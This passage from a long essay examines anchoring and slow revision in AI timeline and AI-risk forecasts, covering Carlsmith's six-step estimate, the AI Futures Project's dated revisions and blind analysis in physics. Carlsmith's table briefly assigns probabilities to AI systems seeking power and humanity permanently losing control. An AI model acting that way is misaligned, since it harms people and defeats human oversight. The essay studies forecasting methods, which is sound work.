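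One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and roughly 10% risk were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020. He said it published reports to advance the discussion, not to promote those estimates. He also pointed out that one of its reports produced a much later date than Cotra's, and that Davidson's produced a much earlier one. Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, but such reports usually took more than a year, so Davidson had probably reached his main conclusions before opinion shifted.

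Another commenter said that many staff had thought the risk was above 10% and the median under 30 years. He believed that most of the organisation's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios, partly because staff thought they could do more about those. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky had written that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10%, and that this was an important reason for the priority he gave the subject. This is good evidence that the organisation didn't act as if 2050 were certain, but weaker evidence about which numbers outsiders thought they were supposed to believe.

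The former grantee recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. They refused to give it because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs", so at least one person there evidently considered anchoring a real danger. The grantee found this frustrating and insisted that he and his colleagues had strong opinions of their own. But he also thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money, and that people around Yudkowsky deferred to him in the same way. He thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

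A third commenter described a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that saying so publicly would encourage others to build AI without convincing them it was dangerous. If this was common, the published record was missing some of the shortest timelines, and anyone who used it to judge informed opinion would have chosen too late a date. All these accounts are recollections from people with a stake in the argument, and none shows any researcher changing an estimate.

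### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's report, published as a draft in 2021, calculates a risk instead of a date. He split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
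| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to these inputs have a large combined effect. The result would be 10% if the first five were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, and 2.6% if they were 57%, 70%, 35%, 57% and 35%. Few readers could say that 74% was less reasonable than 65% for the first step. Someone with a result already in mind could therefore reach it using inputs that all looked reasonable, without realising they were doing so.

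Carlsmith knew the earlier estimates. In a discussion of the draft, he listed the public ones that came to mind most readily: Ord's 10%, the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and the 5% from the 2008 Oxford conference. His own result was also 5%. The match may reflect anchoring, though 5% is a common answer anyway. He said he held his numbers very lightly, and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. In 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

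Reviewers who answered the same six questions reached totals from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). These estimates differ by a factor of almost four million, although both men had seen Carlsmith's 5%. Like the XPT, this suggests that a published number has little influence on people who already have firm views. It also shows that setting out the steps did little to make the answer depend less on who gave it.

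Some critics think the format pushes estimates down. If an author is reluctant to sound certain and understates each of six probabilities by a tenth, the product falls by almost half. Carlsmith replied that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and he added a version with fewer steps. An experienced forecaster in the discussion also defended the approach, saying that people often overestimate the chance of a dramatic event until they consider each thing it requires. But he noted that listing many separate routes to disaster can make people overestimate the risk.

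The critic who began that discussion admitted that he had objected to the conclusion before finding a faulty step. The same habit can bias an author. As with Kuhn's thermometer, objecting this way can be reasonable for someone with strong independent grounds for a different answer. But if every reviewer did it and expected the same answer, review would pull reports towards that answer.

He complained more broadly that people in effective altruism had repeatedly published low numbers for social reasons. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. He believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10%. Karnofsky's 2016 statement had also given only a lower limit, "at least 10%", for the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This was enough to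 justify Karnofsky's plans, but readers could easily remember it as his estimate.

The argument led to the 2021 survey of AI safety workers, whose median estimate was 30%. This result gives some support to the claim that many specialists' estimates were well above the published range. One participant pointed out that each side's numbers leaned in a predictable direction, because organisations that wanted to seem credible had a reason to publish low estimates and people who thought the risk was high were more likely to work on safety. Carlsmith agreed that it could be prudent to focus on the higher estimates when deciding what to work on, but said he had tried to give his best guess without pushing it up or down.

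## How AI forecasters revise their own published dates

A forecaster can anchor on her own last number as well as on other people's. She then changes it too little when news arrives, and needs several revisions to reach the number that the news already justified. The economist William Nordhaus set out a test for this in 1987. If a forecast uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict its next change, because the forecast would already reflect any known reason to change it. Nordhaus found that economic and energy forecasts often failed this test, because upward revisions tended to be followed by more upward revisions.

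Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of outperforming top experts by 2035. Next year she will see the result of an experiment that she thinks has a one in four chance of succeeding. If success would raise her estimate to 50%, failure must lower it to 10%, because a quarter of 50% plus three-quarters of 10% is 20%. She knows her estimate will change, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average zero.

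Suppose some news justifies moving from 10% to 50%, but a forecaster gives her previous answer a weight of 0.6 each time she publishes. Her next four estimates will be 26%, 36%, 41% and 45%, even if nothing else happens, and anyone who knew her habit could predict the later steps from the first. If fresh news keeps arriving, the correlation between each change and the next will equal the weight. But a correlation estimated from *n* changes has a chance error of about 1/√*n*, so detecting a weight of 0.4 would take about 25 changes, and hardly any AI forecaster has published that many.

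The rule that a forecaster should expect her revisions to average zero applies to probabilities, but not strictly to median dates. Suppose she thinks AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, so her median is 2030. Next year's news is equally likely to raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%, so the expected change in probability is zero. But her median will stay at 2030 in the first case and move to 2060 in the second, so she should expect it to move 15 years later on average. Medians also tend to move later as years pass without AI arriving. A run of later medians can therefore be consistent with sound forecasting, while a run of earlier ones is harder to explain this way.

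### Eight years of dates from two forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has published an unusually full record of how its members have revised their forecasts. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones from its regular updates.

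| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record | None given |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record | Different event: a "point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | None given |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 | Data (Lifland): AI did better on tests than he had expected |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably data, such as GPT-4 |
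| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Modelling, and data on AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Modelling |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Modelling and data (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Data (Kokotajlo); modelling (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Modelling |
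| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mostly data |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Modelling, and a changed definition |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | Same | Data: METR's report on Anthropic |

The earliest entries, Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050, are rough reconstructions from the chance he gave AI of matching people by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in 2020.

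The group has also changed the milestone it uses to forecast when AI will automate programming. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced this milestone with an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland's median for this was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. An automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone, so Lifland's forecast moved back by more than the apparent two years.

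Three months later, both men moved their dates for an automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the main reason was that AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo also cut the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

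Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, but their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarified what they were forecasting. Their dates are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Their documents had previously implied that they allowed for political delays, though some of them had not. A change like this can bring a date forward without any news about AI.

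Readers often missed the distinction between a forecaster's most likely year and his median. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and also because "it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they tried to describe what was most likely, but that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. When the later dates appeared, several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with the new medians. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog reported trusting the group less after a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, though Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years.

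### Whose numbers moved them

In 2021 Lifland's median was 31 years later than Kokotajlo's. At Lifland's next five revisions the gap was 21, 11, 8, 5 and 3 years, so on average he closed a little over a third of it each time. This pattern is consistent with repeated anchoring on Kokotajlo's number, with a weight close to the 0.4 typical of laboratory experiments.

The match is probably a coincidence, because Lifland gives other reasons for most of the steps, including test results and a model he helped build. He was also wary of being influenced at first. In 2021 he used roughly the same dates as Karnofsky and discounted the views of people in AI safety, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to join the field. But he can't fully remember why he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with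 shorter timelines. That update was justified if they gave him good arguments, but he doesn't say whether they did.

Lifland and Kokotajlo influenced each other. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, though he suspected that recent events had made him receptive to it. Their dates stopped converging after April 2025. The gap widened to about five years in November and was still about four years the following spring, which is hard to reconcile with a steady pull towards each other.

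Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast shows how someone else's opinion can slow a revision. One of his methods used "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. He put it at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift minus one was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months. The AI Futures Project explains that he was partly deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who both thought progress was slower. Uplift minus one has to double 4.2 times for uplift to go from 2 to 20, so a simple calculation gives about May 2028 with his figure and November 2027 with the surveys' figure. Deference added at most six months to his date, since he also thought the staff were probably exaggerating.

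Less than three months later, the whole team moved to earlier dates. If the staff surveys were roughly right, Kokotajlo would have done better to trust them. But he couldn't have known this in August, and it was reasonable to give some weight to two well-informed colleagues.

The group has also used its old scenario to make new forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that real progress was going at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By August 2026 their estimate was 70–90%. In the scenario, coding is automated 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years, which points to mid-2027. The new date is calculated from the old one. Real data determine the pace, so the date can move a long way, but any mistake in the scenario about how much progress is needed to automate coding carries over. Kokotajlo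 gave this method little weight, moving his August forecast one month earlier because of it.

Other people also compare their views with the group's published dates. In a comment on the forum version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster claimed to be somewhere between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking their own numbers, they said they were close to Lifland on both main milestones and admitted that their views weren't very stable. Without the check, readers would have had only the first claim, which was mostly a guess about how the forecaster's views compared with the other two.

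### Were the changes predictable?

Kokotajlo's AGI median changed eleven times between 2018 and November 2026, and only two of those changes reversed direction. If each change were equally likely to continue or reverse the last, two or fewer reversals would occur about 5% of the time. Lifland's ten changes also include only two reversals, and under the same assumption two or fewer would occur about 9% of the time. Both results are consistent with slow revision, but they aren't independent, because the two forecasters work together and watch the same AI systems.

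The result for Kokotajlo also depends on how we count. The dates he gave in August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026 all came within about half a year, and could be one change of mind reported three times. If we count them as one, the 5% becomes 14%. The record also mixes milestones and definitions. Kokotajlo's two largest changes were 20 years each, and someone reluctant to abandon an old number would not make changes that large.

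A few entries give a probability for a fixed year, and the rule does apply to those. In 2021 Lifland thought AI had a bit more than a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2036. His estimate was about 20% in July 2022, and by mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, which implies roughly 50%. A forecaster who uses all her information and starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%, so Lifland's rise was unusual but not remarkable. Many other people's estimates rose in the same years, but largely because of the same events.

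The stronger evidence for slow revision is in the forecasts' inputs. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that this horizon had doubled about every 135 days (four and a half months) that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The December 2025 model still used a doubling time of five and a half months. Kokotajlo and Lifland only moved to four and four and a half months, respectively, the following April, eight months after they had evidence for the faster rate.

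Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026. The best measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the trend had sped up and guessed 24 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast was much too conservative. The title of her post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), suggests that the error was predictable. So does her timeline report, where she also assumed slower progress than her main source had measured.

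It is sensible to give an old trend some weight when a few good months might be a fluke. METR's range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours. A forecaster who always compromises between the old trend and the new one will predict progress that is too slow when it really has sped up and too fast when it hasn't. Most of our examples come from a period when it had. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a counterexample, in which forecasts overshot, and concludes that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much as a result.

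### Crowds, and swings in opinion

Forecasts by large groups have also moved mostly in one direction. On Metaculus, the median date for general AI was 2060 in 2020 and 2052 in 2022, when Alexander reviewed Cotra's report. According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), it was 2032–33 for most of 2025 and 2031 in February 2026. If earlier and later changes were equally likely, all three changes would be towards earlier dates one time in eight.

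Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which has to meet a lower standard. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. No AI had met the question's definition by that month, and by February the median was around 2027. The crowd had revised its forecast in the right direction, but by slightly too much.

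A crowd's median date can lag even if none of its members anchors. Some people enter a forecast and never update it, and others join later with different opinions, so the median partly reflects who has visited recently. People can also usually see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own, which makes copying easy. Metaculus keeps a continuous record, and the probability for a fixed year is a better test of predictable changes in it than the median date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has answers from the same people in both rounds, which avoids changing membership, but two rounds provide only one change per person.

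Opinion outside these forecasts has sometimes swung too much, the opposite of anchoring. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls spending late 2025 preparing a video on why experts' dates were getting later, and says opinion had reversed by the time he released it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he called them a powerful alien tool. Yet an index combining 40 tests of AI ability had been rising at about the same rate since September 2024, two to three times faster than before.

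Greenblatt's post helps explain how dates could move later during a period of fast progress. He had thought AI might improve very quickly in 2025, but it improved only somewhat faster than usual. Forecasters should react to the difference between what happened and what they expected, and fast progress can still fall short of expectations. This doesn't explain Karpathy's reversal, which was a reaction to large improvements in tools he had just tried.

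These reversals count against anchoring on a fixed number. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for two years, moved to the end of 2030, and had returned to around 2027 or 2028 by November 2026. Someone anchored on 2027 would have found it hard to move away from that date. The famous scenario could have pulled his estimate back, but METR's report is a better explanation because it also led people who had never endorsed 2027 to revise their dates.

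### Updates that people could have foreseen

Joe Carlsmith applied the same rule to fear in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He noticed that people, himself included, often become more worried when they see an impressive AI system, even if they already expected such systems and so learned nothing new. He recommends that people imagine how worried they would be if they saw far more capable AI, and that they worry more now if they expect to see it.

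The rule puts a lower limit on today's estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of superhuman AI by 2040, and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it arrived, should already put that risk at 30% or more. This doesn't mean that everyone's p(doom) is too low, because a person may also expect to lower their estimate if AI progress stalls or safety research goes well. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, replying to a question about *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, thought that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out over the past few years.

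Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same complaint as Carlsmith about timelines revised in November 2026. He agrees with the direction of the changes but thinks many should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. In April, Lifland and Kokotajlo had noted that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than they did, but gave those views little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

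Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are now updating too quickly and that their changes are suspiciously one-sided. He points out that METR's report is about AI speeding up AI research, so it provides no evidence on whether such AI would soon surpass people at everything else. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. He suspects that people who choose "12x" would not say they had become 1,100% more productive. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

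The November revision followed evidence that the team had considered unlikely. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If 4% was a fair summary of the evidence in August, a large jump was the correct response and nobody could have predicted it. If Mowshowitz is right that the companies' statements already pointed to faster progress, the 4% was too low, and the forecasters had been slow to revise before making one large change.

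## Blinding in physics and in AI forecasting

Lawrence's experimenters, like forecasters who build timeline models, saw the answer after every change, so they could stop looking for faults when it seemed right. Physicists have a remedy called blind analysis, which hides the result from the analysts until they have fixed their method. This differs from a double-blind drug trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

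Frank Dunnington did one of the first blind analyses in physics in 1932, when he measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. Earlier values disagreed widely. His formula included the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be close to 340 degrees. Oser (2010) explains in *Blind Analyses* that Dunnington asked his machinist to build the apparatus near that angle but not to tell him the exact figure. He made all his corrections before measuring the true angle, then put it into the formula and published the result. In his paper he warned how easy it is to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for example by looking for corrections that move the result in the desired direction.

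The angle was a good thing to hide because it affected only the final answer, so Dunnington could check the rest of his experiment for faults without knowing its value.

### The steps of a blind analysis

Most modern experiments hide a number in a computer program instead of a part of the apparatus. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe how the KTeV experiment did this when it measured a subtle form of CP violation in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 0.0015. KTeV's program showed the physicists only this:

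displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + *C*

The computer chose the sign and the offset *C* at random and kept both secret. The physicists could see how much a correction changed the result, but not whether it brought the result closer to anyone else's. The offset came from a bell curve with a width of about 0.006, four times the highest prediction. A much narrower curve would have let the physicists infer the true result from the displayed one.

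An offset doesn't work in a search for a rare event, because the result is a count. Around 1990, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a kaon decay that theory forbids. A real decay would have appeared inside a small box on a graph of two measured quantities, so they hid everything in the box. They used the data outside it to set rules for rejecting false signals and to estimate how many would remain. Then they opened the box and found it empty. If they had seen inside while setting the rules, they could have adjusted one to remove an unwanted event, since almost every event has something odd about it.

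Physicists looking for the Higgs boson did much the same after the 2011 data hinted at a new particle with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. They hid that range in the new data until their model fitted the rest. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, physicists on the LUX search for dark matter couldn't hide part of their data, because they needed to look at all of it to recognise stray particles. Colleagues instead added fake signals and revealed at the end which ones were fake.

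Small choices can greatly affect a result when the analyst sees their effect. Oser imagines a student who has about 2,500 events and ten rules for selecting them. Each rule's threshold could reasonably be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, and the student picks whichever value makes the signal look strongest. In 1,000 simulated data sets with no signal, this raised the chance of a seemingly strong result (three standard deviations) from 0.2% to 4.5%. Carlsmith had similar freedom in choosing his six probabilities.

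The analysts also decide in advance which checks to do. Oser recommends listing every check they would make if the answer turned out to be absurd, and then making all of them before they see it. This deals directly with Lawrence's problem, because an answer that looks right gets the same checks as one that looks wrong. At BABAR, another particle physics experiment, colleagues often reviewed an analysis while it was still blind, and Roodman reports that the result came out only once a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. *Addressing researcher fraud* describes a similar order for drug trials, in which researchers get their plan approved, test their programs and lock the data before anyone learns who took the drug. (The *Addressing researcher fraud* version also requires a justification for any later change to the data.)

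Before removing the offset or opening the box, the analysts commit to publishing the result. Otherwise they could abandon an unwelcome one, and the published record would be as biased as before. If they find a mistake afterwards, Oser advises them to publish the blind answer, the corrected answer and the reason for the change. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a blinded psychology experiment, reports a small typing error that the researchers found in their code after unblinding. This disclosure lets readers judge whether the correction was as unambiguous as the researchers claimed.

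### Free quarks and the strength of gravity

William Fairbank's search for free quarks is a striking case of a result that disappeared under blinding. Quarks have charges of one-third or two-thirds of the electron's, but physicists believe that they always stay bound inside larger particles with whole-number charges. Fairbank's group levitated small niobium spheres in a magnetic field and measured charges of −0.343 ± 0.011, 0.001 ± 0.033 and +0.328 ± 0.007 electron charges, two of which are very close to a third in magnitude. Other groups found no free quarks, and the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that Fairbank's group add unknown random numbers to the data before doing the calculations. Jeng reports that when the group removed these numbers at the end, the charges were +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02.

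Neither of these is a third or a whole number, and nobody has since found credible evidence of free fractional charges, so the blind values were probably wrong too. The experiment seems to have had a fault that blinding couldn't fix, although blinding did remove the agreement with theory. The comparison is also based on very few spheres. Oser says that the group used new data for the blind test, while Jeng's account suggests that they reanalysed the old data. If the data were new, something other than the blinding may also have changed.

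In April 2026, Stephan Schlamminger and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported the result of a much larger blinded experiment, a ten-year effort to measure the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. They used the apparatus from an earlier experiment at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, whose result was higher than most others. *One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics* (Lea, 2026) reports that Schlamminger worried about what he called "intellectual phase locking", in which a physicist subconsciously stops work when a measurement matches expectations. The measurement depends on the masses of several metal cylinders, so his colleague Patrick Abbott changed their recorded weights by a secret amount and put the number in an envelope.

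Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. A conference abstract from that year, *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, already described the measurement as blind, so other physicists knew a result was coming. He opened the envelope during a talk on 11 July 2024. The secret number had to be large and negative for his result to match the French value, and the number in the envelope was negative but too large. According to NIST, the final value is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% below the French one. Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that it is also below the internationally recommended value.

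The team hoped to reproduce a number and published a different one, which is how blinding is supposed to work. This doesn't show that an unblinded team would have reproduced the number. Schlamminger's team had also replaced a part of the balance and rewritten its software, and either change could have affected the result. The team learned the secret number in July 2024 and then spent nearly two more years on analysis, so any changes made in that period were not blind. The abstract in NIST's catalogue for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, which is lower than the announced value by about one stated error.

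Blinding also did not remove other errors. The team measured the constant in four ways, using copper or sapphire masses and a balance that was either free to turn or held still by an electric force. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, finds that the four values disagree by almost three times as much as expected from their stated errors. Chi-squared is 25 for 3 degrees of freedom, and a disagreement this large should occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. The differences between the free and held measurements are consistent with a small constant error in the measured twisting force, which would distort the result whether or not anyone knew the answer.

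### Does hiding the answer change results?

Biologists have better comparisons of blinded and unblinded work than physicists do. In *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, one experimenter measured the size of certain nerve connections in healthy mice and in mice with a form of motor neurone disease. When the experimenter didn't know which mice were diseased, there was no significant difference. When the experimenter did know, and measured the same slices of tissue plus some others, the connections in the diseased mice came out about 20% smaller (*p* = 0.0017). The experimenter didn't know that anyone was testing the effect of blinding. The extra slices could account for some of the change, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference alone.

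Larger comparisons mostly show the same pattern. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that unblinded studies tended to report larger effects and more significant results. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes a review of multiple sclerosis treatments in animals, in which average effects were about 40% larger when assessors knew which animals had been treated. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* examined 224 trials of dental and other oral treatments and found effects 0.19 larger on a standardised scale when patients and assessors were not both blinded. Because the true effects are unknown, these comparisons can't prove that the blinded figures are correct. Researchers who blind their studies may also be more careful in other ways. Pitre,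 Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the earlier evidence from randomised trials as inconsistent.

Most of this evidence is about a different kind of blinding. A person who measures a nerve connection or scores a sick animal can record the result wrongly, and a patient who knows she got the real drug may feel better. An AI forecaster doesn't have these problems, but she may choose inputs, or stop checking them, according to the answer they produce. Fairbank's sphere measurements are closer to her situation than the medical trials are.

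The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) argue that researchers in many more fields should use blind analysis. They think it filters out biased conclusions, makes people consider that they may be wrong and exposes them to patterns they didn't expect. They also say its effectiveness is an empirical question and want funders to pay for tests. In an interview with Stanford University (2015), MacCoun said that blinding should be optional, but that researchers who don't use it should ideally say so. He also said that researchers should label any analysis they do after seeing the answer as "post-blind", and that readers should trust it less.

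Few researchers outside physics seem to have adopted blind analysis. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* examined 515 studies that linked features of the brain to psychological traits, and none reported using it.

### Golub's objection

The physicist Robert Golub (2023, *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*) thinks that his field has adopted blinding to solve a problem it may not have. He takes most of his evidence from Klein and Roodman, who support the method. They compared 83 measurements of four particle properties with the averages published before each measurement and with the values accepted in 2004. The measurements were closer to the earlier averages (chi-squared 131) than to the 2004 values (chi-squared 250). Golub replies that the big shifts came when accuracy improved sharply, which suggests that new techniques, rather than the end of a bias, caused them. Klein and Roodman concede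 that shared techniques could explain the pattern and that they can't say conclusively whether bias has affected physics. They still recommend blinding because it takes little effort and would protect against bias if there is any.

Golub thinks blinding has drawbacks. The KTeV physicists had to reveal their hidden sign early because they couldn't fully assess their errors without it. Blinding can also hide something unexpected. Golub quotes a story from Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay, in which the physicists concentrated on reducing false signals and missed a real one that they could have seen on the first day. The story is a fair warning about hidden boxes, but it is also an example of the problem that blinding is meant to reduce. The physicists looked in the wrong place because they trusted a published number from an earlier experiment, which put the decay's frequency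 below one in a million when it was about one in ten thousand.

Golub also objects to a gravity experiment at Irvine, whose physicists had an outsider keep the exact mass of one component secret from them. They published their blind result even though they later improved the analysis. He sees this as publishing a result known to be wrong merely because it was blind, but Klein and Roodman mention only improvements. Publishing both versions also lets readers see how far the result moved once the physicists knew the answer.

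His strongest point for AI forecasting is that a strange answer can reveal a faulty method. Cotra's lifetime method implied that transformative AI should arrive almost immediately, which gave her good reason to suspect the method. If she had been unable to see the date, she might have published it uncorrected. Medical researchers solved a similar problem. They feared that blinded doctors would not notice a treatment harming patients, and MacCoun's answer is a separate monitoring team that can see the results. A forecaster could likewise ask a colleague to watch the true output and speak up only if it falls outside limits they agreed on beforehand.

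### What an AI forecaster can hide

The easiest thing for forecasters to hide from themselves is the output of their own model. In their August 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that they had mostly avoided looking at the results while setting their inputs. They disclosed one exception and some deference to colleagues. This is the closest that AI forecasters have come to a blind analysis. Disclosing the exception also follows Oser's advice. But they relied on self-restraint, since they could have looked at any time. They also knew their previous dates and had used similar models for over a year, so they could probably guess which way a new input would move the date. Deferring to a colleague's input can also bring in the colleague's date, even if nobody looks at the output.

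Hiding other people's numbers is harder, but several groups do it temporarily. The forecasting site Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a time after some questions open, so the first forecasters answer without seeing it. This does little for its old questions about general AI, whose medians have been public for years. The XPT's private first round had a similar weakness, because its background material listed published estimates.

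The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is also based on a private first round. Experts answer alone, a moderator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts revise. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared the final Delphi answers with a simple average of answers from people who never communicated. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of these experiments asked students factual questions, which is a poor test of how well the method works for experts forecasting 2100.

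Other experiments show why the first round should be private. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Those who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the groups' averages did not become more accurate. However, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that averages improved when everyone was equally well connected, because people who were far from the truth moved more than people who were close to it. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether it was good or bad. AI forecasting looks more like the second arrangement, since the forum users Clarke surveyed relied heavily on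 the same five people.

Removing the author's name could reduce that kind of influence. The XPT experts who relied on Toby Ord's figure might have given it less weight if they had read his reasoning without knowing whose it was. But the name is also evidence, because some people have studied the question longer or have better forecasting records. A compromise is to judge the reasoning before learning the name.

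Reviewers can judge a method without seeing the author's name or the result. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) report giving 29 teams the same data and asking whether football referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players. The organisers circulated each team's description of its methods, without names or results, for the other teams to criticise. The teams saw one another's answers only after revising their work. Twenty found a significant link, nine did not, and the estimated effect size varied widely. Reviewers of an AI timeline could likewise judge its inputs before learning whether they gave 2030 or 2060. Carlsmith's reviewers had all seen his 5%, so those who thought it was too low knew that they needed higher probabilities.

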